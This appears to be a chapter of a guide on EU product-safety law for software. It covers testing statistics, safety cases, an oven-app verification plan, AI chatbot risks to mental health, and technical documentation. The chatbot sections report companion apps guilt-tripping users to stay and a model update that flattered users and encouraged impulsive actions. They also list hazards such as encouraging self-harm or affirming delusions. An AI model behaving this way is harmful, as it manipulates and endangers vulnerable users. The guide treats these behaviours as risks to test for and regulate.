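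This saving depends on the two parts failing independently. Experiments with separately written versions of the same program have repeatedly found that the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle. A button check inside the oven differs more from the app than a second version of the app would, but the check and the app could still both fail if they took the time from the same faulty clock.

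The 300 trials also have to differ in the ways that real use differs. Three hundred identical commands to the same oven amount to little more than one trial of the code. The testers should vary the firmware, the time of day, the state of the door and what happened just before each command, including a power cut. The rule does not apply to attackers, because they search for the one input that fails.

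### The argument over the limits of testing

Butler and Finelli applied similar reasoning to aircraft. For a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion, they calculated that testers would wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000. Fixing bugs as they were found would also take too long. In one program they examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, reaching the target would take 23 fixes, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

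The paper makes an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing even to the aircraft target takes only 1.3 years. An oven app is slow in this sense, and a simulator working at that speed could run ten years of daily commands in about six minutes. However, the paper warns that checking whether each answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

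Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They found that an observer who has seen t hours without a failure, and knows nothing else, should expect only a 50:50 chance of another t hours without one. More generally, the chance of a further s hours without a failure is t/(t + s). If we count uses instead of hours, 3 million trials without a failure give about a 23% chance that the next 10 million uses will all succeed. Other evidence, such as the developer's record with similar products, raises that confidence, but not dramatically.

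Faster computers have since made large test runs cheap. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* but argued that it shifts the doubt to the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether a result is correct. If the simulated oven always confirms a command and the real one sometimes does not, a billion simulated trials will miss the problem. They also denied having set a fixed limit for all software. How much anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the money available for testing.

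Daniels and Tudor object to the whole approach because it usually assumes that the probability of failure is the same in every trial. Salako and Zhao (2022) call that assumption mathematically convenient. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it can run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. Similarly, a counter that overflows on its 65,536th use would show no failures before then.

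Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, replied that testing a date-dependent program without sampling the dates is "a textbook mistake" and no reason to give up statistics. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, likewise argued that Daniels and Tudor's examples break the Bernoulli model's conditions. Littlewood and Strigini cite the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England, which was allowed to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. Statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that the system met this limit. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 3,000 demands without a failure.

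The two sides disagree less about the oven than they appear to. Both accept that testing cannot demonstrate the extreme reliability required of aircraft. Daniels and Tudor also concede that the assumption may hold for a simple software interlock that keeps no record of earlier events. The button check is nearly that simple, since the oven has to store only the time of the last button press. The app, with its accounts, schedules and clocks, is the kind of program that worries Daniels and Tudor, so its 300,000 failure-free trials are much less trustworthy evidence than the button check's 300.

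The newest work, by Salako and Muhammad, examines failure data for software that decides whether to intervene in a self-driving car's plans. The software can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should, but a log may record only that it failed. They found that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims about reliability, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. The oven firm's logs should therefore distinguish an oven that fails to heat from one that heats by itself, rather than recording both as "command failed", because the second fault is far more dangerous and can start a fire.

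### Does following a standard make software safer?

If testing cannot demonstrate enough, a firm might rely on having followed a good process, but little evidence supports this. Fusani and Lami (2014), in *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards*, drew on years of assessing companies and concluded that a product's conformity does not by itself make it fit for safe use. They found that engineers often wrote the required documents afterwards "to show to inspectors", and that the groups drafting the standards had no representatives of end users. However, this is a short position paper without measurements, and only one of its six examples involves a project that failed.

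The best evidence for software safety standards comes from aviation. Daniels and Tudor point to nearly 30 years of experience with DO-178B and its successor DO-178C, the main standards for aircraft software. About 27,000 commercial jets were in service when they wrote, and investigators had not attributed any loss of an aircraft in passenger service to such software failing to meet its requirements. This record is impressive, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how much the standards contributed, because aviation also has experienced engineers, strict regulators and trained pilots.

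In their reply, Littlewood and Strigini called this a "hand-waving" statistical argument. To support it, they wrote, someone would have to show that most of the systems actually reached the required reliability and that they did so because of the standard. Their 1993 paper shows how slowly such evidence accumulates. If all n products built with a method have succeeded, and nothing else is known about the method, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 6 in 7 after five successes.

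Few studies compare failures in use between similar products built with and without a standard, which would be convincing evidence of whether the standard reduces failures. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what following its practices proved about a finished system. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 survey of vehicle standards describes what each one requires but does not estimate how many failures it prevents.

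The standards are still worth following, because a documented architecture and a list of third-party components help a firm find faults whether or not anyone has measured the effect. But Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, warns that a company that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk where it could have measured reliability directly. The reliability of the oven button can be measured directly, since 300 trials are practical. An authority should give more weight to the results of those trials than to a certificate for the firm's development process.

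### Putting the evidence together in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that links a claim about safety to the evidence for it. The GPSR does not require one, but a safety case is a good way to organise the analysis and test results that the technical documentation must contain. *Towards a Cross-domain Software Safety Assurance Process for Embedded Systems* (Zeller, Höfig and Rothfelder, 2014) outlines a process in which the safety case comes last, after the hazard analysis, the safety requirements, and verification and validation.

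The claim has to be specific. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) makes explicit claims part of its approach because no system can be dependable in every respect and under all conditions. "The oven app is safe" is too vague to test. Part of a usable safety case might look like this:

- **Claim:** over an oven's life, the chance that a remote command starts it without anyone having prepared it is at most 1 in 10,000.
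  - The app and server cause an unwanted start command in at most 1 in 100 households. *Evidence:* simulated trials, code review and fault injection.
  - The oven rejects at least 99% of such commands. *Evidence:* 300 clean trials on real ovens.
  - The same fault is unlikely to defeat both. *Evidence:* a design review showing that the check runs on the oven's own controller and clock.

The structure shows where the argument is weak. Here the weakest point is the third, which is supported by a review but no measurements.

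A firm can easily collect evidence that supports its claim and overlook the rest. To counter this, a firm using Assurance 2.0, an approach Salako and Muhammad mention, explicitly addresses "defeaters", or reasons why its argument might be wrong. For the button, defeaters could include people pressing it every morning out of habit without looking inside the oven, or taping it down. The firm can program the oven to ignore a button that someone holds down, but only a trial in real kitchens will show how strong the habit is.

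### A verification plan for the oven app

The plan below covers the most important hazards. Its limits and numbers are illustrative, and it assumes that the oven's maker agrees to add the button.

| Hazard | Measure | Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oven starts although nobody prepared it | The oven accepts a remote start only after a button press | Send 300 start commands to unprepared ovens under varied conditions | No starts |
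| An "on" command arrives late or twice | The oven rejects duplicates and commands more than 30 seconds old | Delay commands by 29 seconds, 31 seconds and four hours; send some twice; restart the server midway | The oven rejects every late or duplicate command |
| The app confuses summer and winter time | Commands carry universal time | Simulate both clock changes, 29 February and New Year's Eve | Every scheduled start is within one minute of the chosen time |
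| "Off" never reaches the oven | The oven stops by itself at the end of the set cooking time | Cut the connection at each point between phone and oven | Heating always stops on time |
| The app shows "off" while the oven is hot | The app shows "off" only after the oven confirms it, and displays the temperature | Block the confirmation; show the screens to 60 people, including some who are colour-blind | The app never shows an unconfirmed "off"; nobody takes a hot oven for a cool one |
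| A phone in a pocket starts the oven | The user has to slide a control and then confirm | Replay 30,000 recorded pocket touches | No completed start |
| A stranger uses a stolen password | A new phone must be paired at the oven | An outside tester tries the password and recorded commands | No starts |
| Food spoils while it waits in the oven | Permission from the button expires after two hours | Send commands after 1 hour 59 minutes and 2 hours 1 minute | The oven accepts the first and rejects the second |
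| Someone leaves a tray or box in the oven | A label by the button says to check the oven first | Hide a tray in the oven and watch 60 people prepare it | At least 57 remove the tray |

The last row has the weakest pass criterion. If exactly 57 people remove the tray, the true share who would miss it could be as high as 1 in 8, by a calculation similar to the rule of three. If many people miss it, a bigger label probably won't be enough, and the firm might ask for a sensor or camera inside the oven.

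The two-hour limit also deliberately prevents a parent who leaves at eight from starting the lasagne at five, even though that was the main reason for buying the app. Some customers will look for a way around the limit, and the field trial should identify the methods they use.

The firm should write down the pass criteria before testing begins, because it is easy to find reasons to lower them once the results are in. The testers use the build that the firm intends to release and record the exact versions of the app, the server code and the oven's firmware. If a test fails, they keep the result on file, find the cause and look for the same mistake elsewhere. Some tests may need to be repeated after a later update.

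Most of the measures depend on the oven. If its maker will not cooperate, the firm can still buy a few ovens and test them from the outside, but it cannot review their code or learn in time that an update has changed how they respond. In that case, the firm should release the app without remote start.

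## Assessing AI features and risks to mental health

The tests planned for the oven app assume that developers decided how it behaves, which is not quite true if the app learns when a household eats and preheats the oven without being asked. Article 6(1)(h) of the GPSR covers such "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities", but the EU did not define them.

### What changes when software learns, predicts or writes

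A learning function changes its behaviour after release, using data from its users. Two ovens with the same version number can behave differently within a month, so a test on one is weak evidence about the other. If a family roasts a chicken every Sunday, the app learns to heat the oven on Sundays, even when the family is away. No developer can test everything an app might learn, but the firm can limit what the app may do as a result. The firm can assume that the learning part will eventually take the worst action available to it, and check that this action is safe. The worst outcome is an annoying notification if the app can only suggest preheating, but a fire if it can start the oven itself, in which case the firm needs the button check as much as before.

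A predictive function is sometimes wrong even when its code contains no mistake, so the developer has to choose which errors to tolerate. For example, a filter that screens chatbot conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts might catch 95% of the conversations that contain them and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. If 1 conversation in 1,000 contains such thoughts, then out of 100,000 conversations the filter catches 95, misses 5 and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so more than nine in ten flags are wrong. This many false alarms is acceptable if the chatbot responds to a flag by asking how the person is and showing a helpline number, but not if it calls the police.

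Generative software, such as a chatbot built on a large language model, normally composes its answers with some randomness. The same message can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next, so testers have to send it many times. Whether an answer is safe also depends on who reads it. For example, tips for skipping dinner that are harmless to most adults are dangerous to a teenager with an eating disorder.

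### Where the AI Act ends and the GPSR begins

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its most demanding requirements, such as those on risk management and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is used in a sensitive field listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, or because it is connected to a product covered by one of the safety laws in Annex I, such as those on toys, medical devices and gas appliances.

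The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two conditions for the Annex I route. The AI must be a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I or a safety component of such a product, and the product must require a conformity assessment by an outside body. The Commission expects many smart home appliances to fail at least one condition.

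AI outside the high-risk category must still be safe. According to recital 166 of the AI Act (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu), the GPSR "would apply as a safety net" for AI related to products that are not high-risk. The European Commission's GPSR guidelines also apply the regulation to "low-risk" AI products. That label can mislead, because a chatbot outside the high-risk category can still encourage a user to self-harm.

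| | Companion chatbot | Talking toy | AI that controls combustion in a gas boiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk under the AI Act? | Usually not, unless it infers emotions from a voice or face, or is a medical device that needs outside assessment | Only if the AI is a safety component and the toy falls under the outside-assessment rule | Yes, if its failure could cause a fire or carbon monoxide and the boiler needs outside assessment |
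| Other main safety rules | CRA | Toy and radio rules, CRA | Gas appliance rules |
| Role of the GPSR | General safety requirement and internal risk analysis, on the Commission's reading | General safety requirement for risks that other laws leave out; accident reports and recall rules | The same as for the toy |

Even if the chatbot is not high-risk, the AI Act requires its provider to ensure that users know they are dealing with AI, a duty that took effect on 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The act also bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, such as their age or a disability, in ways that distort their behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

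**The toy** is the hardest of the three to classify. AI is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent harm or if its failure endangers people. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, by datalawgy, gives music recommendation in a connected toy as an example of AI that is not a safety component. But the game studio's plush dragon holds conversations, and if it tells a five-year-old to play with matches, its failure endangers the child. The Commission's draft also counts harm to mental health, such as trauma that significantly affects a person's ability to carry out ordinary activities. A maker that decides its talking toy is not high-risk should therefore record its reasons.

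The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), the new toy law, leaves the particular hazards of AI to the AI Act. According to the preamble, a toy's safety assessment should also cover mental health where appropriate, and a toy with an AI safety component can remain high-risk even if its maker avoids an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards.

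The Commission's draft uses a boiler as an example. An AI system that optimises combustion can be a safety component even though it has no safety purpose, because its failure could poison the household. A system that only schedules the heating is not a safety component if its failure would cause nothing worse than a cold house or a higher bill.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties in July, mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready.

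| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most bans on particular AI practices |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
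| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI connected to products under Annex I |
| 1 August 2030 | Most of the new toy law, according to Baker McKenzie (2026) |

AI in machinery, such as a camera system that stops a robotic mower near a child, will mostly fall under separate rules. The Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

A high-risk model already on the market before its deadline can stay on sale without meeting the new duties until its design changes significantly. The GPSR has no such exemption. Until the high-risk duties apply, its general safety requirement presumably covers AI risks that no other law yet addresses.

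Who supervises a chatbot under the AI Act depends on who developed its underlying model. If the chatbot and its general-purpose model come from the same provider or corporate group, the Commission's AI Office generally has exclusive competence. If a small firm rents the model from an unrelated company, national authorities are normally in charge. National authorities enforce the GPSR in both cases.

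### Mental health as a safety risk

The GPSR protects consumers' "health and safety", and its preamble cites the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes mental and social well-being. The Commission concludes in its guidelines that a product's design and foreseeable use should not harm cognitive abilities or cause depression, anxiety or poor sleep. Under recital 23, connected products likely to affect children should meet "the highest standards of safety, security and privacy by design". The GPSR's definition of serious risk includes risks whose effects are not immediate, so it could cover dependence that develops over months.

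It is harder to establish whether chatbots cause such harm. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks, either by text or with one of two voices, for personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialised less. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether people would have been better off without one.

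Chatbots can also help people with mental health problems. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues studied 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Some used Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, for four weeks, while the others were on a waiting list. Among users with depression, symptoms of depression fell by about half, clearly more than in the waiting-list group. However, researchers supervised the conversations, and few companion apps have such supervision.

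Neither trial included children or was large enough to measure rare harm. Even if none of Fang's 981 participants had come to serious harm over four weeks, the risk over that period could still have been as high as about 1 in 330, by the rule of three.

Evidence about particular design features is easier to use. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In more than a third, the chatbot tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty. In experiments with US adults, these tactics prolonged conversations. A company can remove such replies without settling whether chatbots cause loneliness.

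### A companion chatbot worked through

Suppose a small company plans an app with a virtual friend that remembers what users tell it. The company rents the language model from a supplier and rates the app 18+. Teenagers are still foreseeable users, because many will enter a false date of birth. The company should also expect users who are bereaved, depressed or losing touch with reality, since a virtual friend that is always available will appeal to them.

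| Hazard | Scenario | Measure | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice | A user wants to stop taking antidepressants, and the chatbot agrees | The app refers questions about changing medication to a doctor or pharmacist | Ask 50 such questions 100 times each, both alone and late in a long chat |
| Encouragement of self-harm | After weeks of sad conversations, the chatbot agrees that life is pointless | A separate filter checks both sides' messages, ends role-play and offers human help | Simulate users whose mood worsens over 300 messages and several days |
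| Dependence | A teenager stops seeing friends because the companion "gets lonely" | No guilt appeals, claims of suffering or unprompted messages at night | Say goodbye in 1,000 varied chats and count attempts to keep the user |
| Sexual conversation with a minor | A 13-year-old claims to be 18 | Age checks, and no romantic role-play if there are signs of a child | Simulate users who mention homework or their parents |
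| Reinforced delusions | The chatbot agrees that the neighbours are spying on the user | The chatbot acknowledges the fear without confirming the belief | Have clinicians write and score the conversations |
| Sudden loss | An update changes the companion's personality overnight | Advance notice and a gradual change | Try the change with a small group and interview them |

The filter should not run on the same language model as the companion, because a single message could then cause both to fail. A notice that the companion is not a real person should come last in the list of measures, as a warning does for the oven.

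One uncertain figure can change the risk level. Suppose that 1 user in 50 mentions suicidal thoughts at some point, that the chatbot encourages those thoughts in 1 in 100 of these cases, and that 1 in 100 of the users it encourages suffers life-threatening harm as a result. Multiplying these invented figures gives 1 in 500,000, a medium risk in the authorities' grid. If the last figure is 1 in 10, the result is 1 in 50,000 and the risk is high. Nobody can ethically measure that last figure in an experiment, but the company can measure and reduce how often the chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts.

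Assessing a conversational AI feature's risks to mental health requires testing whole conversations. If each reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous and replies are independent, a conversation with 200 replies has about an 18% chance of including at least one dangerous reply. In practice, replies are not independent, because the model takes the earlier conversation as input and one bad reply can make another more likely. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

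*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Performance fell by an average of 39% when users described a task over several messages instead of all at once, mainly because the models became less consistent. The tasks were of kinds such as programming and mathematics, so the results are only indirect evidence about safety.

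Single-question tests are easier to run but leave out this problem. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous and always answered those rated least dangerous. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between the intermediate risk levels, where much of the conversation on a companion app may fall.

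Judging the answers is another source of error. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reported that clinicians rating the chatbot's responses agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. If experts disagree on roughly a quarter of the answers, a 99% pass rate from a single judge is weak evidence. A company can ask judges narrower questions, such as whether the reply named a way to get human help, and have several clinicians discuss whatever those questions don't settle.

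A second language model can play the user, which makes it practical to run thousands of long tests. The model may write more coherently than a distressed teenager would, so people should check a sample of the simulated conversations and add some of their own.

### When the supplier changes the model

OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that its standard tests and user trials had looked good. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process did not include a specific test for this behaviour.

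A company that rents a model can face the same problem when the model changes, even if the company's own code does not. Earlier successes still count as evidence after an ordinary bug fix, but a new model can perform better on average and worse with one group of users. Three thousand conversations without a failure on the old model therefore provide very little evidence about the new one. The published studies have the same limitation, so they are more useful for designing tests than for predicting how current chatbots behave.

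A quick check may not be enough either. If the new model fails in 1 in 250 conversations, a test of 100 conversations has a 67% chance of showing no failure. With 500 conversations, the chance falls to 13%.

The company remains the manufacturer of its chatbot, and Article 9(3) of the GPSR requires it to keep the technical documentation up to date. It should choose a supplier that lets it stay on a fixed version of the model and gives notice before withdrawing that version. The test record should include the model version, the company's standing instructions to the model, the filter and the memory settings, because a change to any of them can alter the chatbot's answers. If the supplier replaces the model without notice, the company needs a way to switch off the riskier functions until it has repeated the tests.

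### Does product-safety law suit these harms?

Supporters of using the GPSR can argue that it is preventive, because an authority can act without waiting for a death or proving that a chatbot caused a particular person's depression. Proof of causation matters more in compensation claims. The law also makes the manufacturer responsible for finding and reducing the risks, and the manufacturer holds the conversation logs, which outsiders cannot normally see. The precautionary principle strengthens the case for acting early.

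Critics can object that the law gives developers no usable threshold. If health means complete mental and social well-being, even a sad novel or a thriller that keeps readers awake might count as unsafe. The severity levels that authorities use fit physical injuries such as burns better than harms such as loneliness. No standard on the GPSR list covers chatbots, and experts disagree about what a good chatbot answer looks like.

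The regulation also lacks a clear way to weigh benefits. It excludes medicines partly because they undergo their own risk-benefit analysis, whereas a consumer product is allowed to present only the minimum risk compatible with its use. It is unclear how an authority should treat an AI companion that comforts a thousand lonely people but makes ten of them more isolated.

The critics' case is strong for loneliness and heavy use, where the evidence is mostly correlational, but much weaker for sexual conversations with children or encouragement of self-harm. Those behaviours are easy to recognise, could cause severe injury, and are not needed for any legitimate use of the product, so an authority could reasonably start with them.

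Consumer law may eventually address compulsive use better. The European Commission's *Commission strengthens consumer protection laws, making them fit for the digital age* (2026) announced a proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it, and the act would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

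The proposal would prohibit traders from designing online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. An authority would not need to show a health risk, so it could be unlawful for an AI companion to make users feel guilty when they say goodbye, even if nobody became ill. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026), the proposal would also let users switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave open how well it would protect people who deal with AI agents in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*.

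The GPSR would continue to apply alongside the new act. The proposal would ban influencers from promoting products that are dangerous under the GPSR, so they could not promote a companion app that an authority had found dangerous.

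## Preparing the technical documentation and product information

A company that has analysed its risks and tested its software already has most of the material for its technical documentation, but it still has to arrange this material so that an official who has never used the product can follow it. Under Article 9 of the EU's GPSR, the manufacturer must draw up this documentation before placing the product on the market, keep it up to date, and hold it ready for market surveillance authorities for ten years afterwards. The manufacturer does not have to publish the documentation or submit it to anyone before release.

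### What goes into the GPSR file

Every file needs a general description of the product and the characteristics that matter for its safety. For the oven app, these include the ability to start a heating element from any distance. They include the app's recipe collection only if tapping a recipe also sets the oven's temperature.

If the product's risks warrant it, the manufacturer adds its risk analysis, the measures it took and its test results. It also lists the standards or other sources it applied. The oven firm might write "IEC 62304: requirements, system testing and problem resolution only", and note that no standard on the GPSR list covers the app.

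The Commission expects a complete list of risks. A firm may hesitate to record a risk it has accepted, because a court could later order it to disclose the file. But leaving the risk out makes it look as if the firm never considered it, which is usually harder to defend than a reasoned decision to accept it.

According to the European Commission's guidelines, the technical file's level of detail should be proportionate to the product's complexity and risks, and the file can be electronic and consist of several documents. A manufacturer does not need documentation for spare parts that it does not make, but its risk analysis must cover any that affect the product's safety. The same approach suits third-party code. The oven firm does not have to write a file for its scheduling library, but it should record what happens if the library gets the time wrong.

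### Adapting the Commission's template

The guidelines include an optional template with fields for material, composition and packaging. A developer who enters "not applicable" in each of them will leave out much of what an authority needs to know about an app. Each field has a rough equivalent in software:

| Field in the template | What to record for software |
|---|---|
| Brand and product name | Publisher and name as they appear in the app store |
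| Model, batch or serial number | Version and build number of the app; release number of the server code |
| Description and picture | Purpose, foreseeable users, and screenshots of every screen that affects safety |
| Packaging, with picture | A saved copy of the store page in each language |
| Characteristics | Platforms, permissions, compatible devices and known limits |
| Material | Remote services, who runs them and what happens when they fail |
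| Composition | Third-party components |
| Each risk and the measures against it | The same, plus the test, its result, the build tested and the risk that remains |

Permissions are the access rights a user grants an app, for example to the camera or notifications. They can affect safety because the user may refuse them. Known limits are things the software cannot do, although a user might assume it can.

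The following extract comes from an invented file for version 4.2 of the oven app. It assumes that the oven's maker has added the button that someone must press before a remote start.

| Entry | Oven app, version 4.2 |
|---|---|
| Identification | Build 1187, with server release 88 |
| Purpose and users | Starts, stops and monitors one model of countertop oven; meant for adults at home, but children may use a parent's phone |
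| Platforms | Android 13 or later, iOS 17 or later |
| Compatible devices | Ovens with firmware 2.6 or later; older ovens do not check for the button press, so the app offers them no remote start |
| Permissions | Bluetooth and notifications; without notifications, the app cannot warn that the oven is still on |
| Remote services | A rented server passes on commands; if it fails, remote "off" does not work, but the oven stops at the end of the set cooking time |
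| Components | 43 third-party components; the scheduling library matters most for safety |
| Known limits | The app cannot detect objects in the oven |
| Dates | Risk analysis completed 14 January 2027; file approved 5 March; release 8 March |

| Risk | Measures | Test and result | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1. The oven starts although nobody prepared it, and causes a fire | The oven accepts a remote start only within two hours of a button press | T1, 24 February, build 1187: 300 commands to unprepared ovens, no starts | At 95% confidence, up to 1 in 100 unwanted commands could still start the oven |
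| R2. The app shows "off" while the oven is hot, and someone touches it | "Off" appears only after the oven confirms it; the app also shows the temperature | T2, 11 February, build 1179: failed on one phone after a lost connection. Repeated 25 February, build 1187: passed on all 14 phones | Someone may overlook the temperature |
| R3. The "food is ready" sound startles someone on a ladder | The app follows the phone's volume and silent mode | No separate test, because the phone controls the sound | The same as for any phone alert |

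The failed run of T2 stays in the file, partly because it shows that the test can detect the fault. R3 is a minor risk, but its entry takes two minutes to write and records why nobody tested it.

### What the CRA adds

From 11 December 2027, the app will also need the technical documentation described in Annex VII of the European Union's CRA.

| Subject | GPSR file | CRA file |
|---|---|---|
| Description | General description and safety characteristics | Intended purpose, software versions that affect compliance, and user instructions |
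| Design | Only what is relevant to safety | System architecture, and how the manufacturer develops, produces and monitors the product |
| Risks | Safety risks and the measures against them | Cybersecurity risk assessment, including how each security requirement applies |
| Components | No list required | Software bill of materials |
| Vulnerabilities | No separate entry | Handling process, disclosure policy, contact address and secure distribution of updates |
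| Support period | No entry | The information used to decide its length |
| Standards | Those applied, in full or in part | The same, plus the solutions chosen where the manufacturer applied none |
| Tests | Outcome of test reports | Reports on the product and on vulnerability handling |
| Declaration | None | Copy of the EU declaration of conformity |
| Retention | Ten years after placing on the market | Ten years or the support period, whichever is longer |

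If a security requirement does not apply to the product, the manufacturer must clearly justify this in the technical documentation. For the support period, the oven firm might record that owners keep a countertop oven for about eight years and that the firm promises updates for the same period.

The **EU declaration of conformity** is a short signed document that identifies the product, the manufacturer, the legislation and any standards used. The manufacturer supplies it with the product, in full or as a one-sentence version with a link to the full text. If several harmonisation laws require a declaration, one document covers them all.

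Micro and small enterprises may use a simplified form for the CRA file. The Commission has to specify this form, and notified bodies must accept it. The oven firm has eight employees, so it should qualify. The form covers only Annex VII, so the firm will still need its GPSR file.

### The software bill of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a piece of software. The CRA requires it to be in a commonly used, machine-readable format. SPDX and CycloneDX are the best-known formats. The Commission may later prescribe a format.

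The list must cover at least the top-level dependencies, which are the components that the developer's own code uses directly. A list limited to these can omit a component that causes an accident. For example, if the oven app's scheduling library takes its clock changes from a separate time-zone database, the list would include the library but not the database. Development tools can usually generate the full list whenever the firm builds a release, so the firm has little reason to stop at the minimum. It should also make a list for its server code, because the CRA treats that code as part of the product.

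When someone discovers a flaw in a library, the firm can search its stored lists to find every release that contains the faulty version. The lists do not show whether the flaw can start the oven, so a developer still has to work that out.

A manufacturer can keep the list confidential, but an authority that needs it to check compliance may obtain it with a reasoned request. A manufacturer that chooses to share the list with users must tell them where to find it.

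The GPSR also requires a business to be able to name, for six years, any business that supplied it with a component or with software embedded in the product. A bill of materials may list a library without its supplier or purchase date, so the firm should add both for every component it bought.

### Using one set of records for both laws

Article 31 of the CRA requires a single set of documentation for high-risk AI systems that are also subject to other EU laws with documentation rules. It does not require this for an ordinary app, but combining the records saves work and prevents contradictions.

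The oven firm can keep one list of hazards and note the possible causes of each. For a late "on" command, it can record the 30-second limit and the delay tests once, then add the outside tester's attempt to replay a command.

The technical documentation should rate safety and security separately. The theft of every customer's password is a serious security problem even if the button prevents the thief from starting any oven.

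Two short indexes link to the shared records, one following Article 9 of the GPSR and the other following Annex VII of the CRA. An official who asks for either file then receives a complete one in a familiar order.

The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), which do not represent its official position, state that a manufacturer may write the technical documentation required by the Act in any language. If an authority asks for it, the manufacturer must supply it in a language that the authority easily understands. The FAQs also note that cybersecurity tests can give different results when repeated, and that an authority may use its own method. The manufacturer should therefore record its test set-up in enough detail for others to reproduce it.

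How long a manufacturer must keep the technical documentation depends on when the ten-year period starts. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that under the Commission's draft guidance on the CRA, a manufacturer places a software version on the market when it first offers that version, provided that no later modification affects compliance. The Commission's GPSR guidelines treat each unit separately, which for an app may mean each download. Suppose a studio releases a game in 2027, never updates it and withdraws it in 2033. It could delete the file in 2037 under the draft CRA guidance, but only in 2043 under the GPSR guidelines. Storage is cheap, so the studio should count from the last download. The Commission has since finalised the CRA guidance, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, so manufacturers should check the final wording.

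### What consumers must be told, and where

| Information | Law | Where the oven firm puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Product name, version and picture | GPSR; CRA for name and version | "About" screen; store page, with icon and screenshots |
| Manufacturer's name, postal address and electronic address | GPSR and CRA | "About" screen and store page |
| EU responsible person | GPSR | Same places, if the manufacturer is outside the EU |
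| Instructions for safe use | GPSR | Set-up screens and help pages in the app |
| Safety warnings | GPSR | Beside the control concerned, and on the store page |
| Instructions for secure use and a contact for reporting vulnerabilities | CRA | Help pages and website |
| Month and year in which security support ends | CRA | Store page, where users see it before downloading |
| CE mark and declaration of conformity | CRA | Website, with a link in the app |

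The GPSR's labelling rules suit physical products better than apps. Identification and contact details must appear on the product or, failing that, on its packaging or in an accompanying document. Article 21 allows businesses to provide them digitally only in addition. Read literally, these rules might seem to require a paper document even for downloaded software.

I think an app's screens are better read as part of the product, so a notice on the "About" screen is already "on" it. Article 21 would then mainly prevent a kettle maker from replacing the label with a QR code. As far as I know, no court has confirmed this reading for apps, so the firm should make the notice as easy to find as a label. Users should be able to open it without logging in, even when the server is down.

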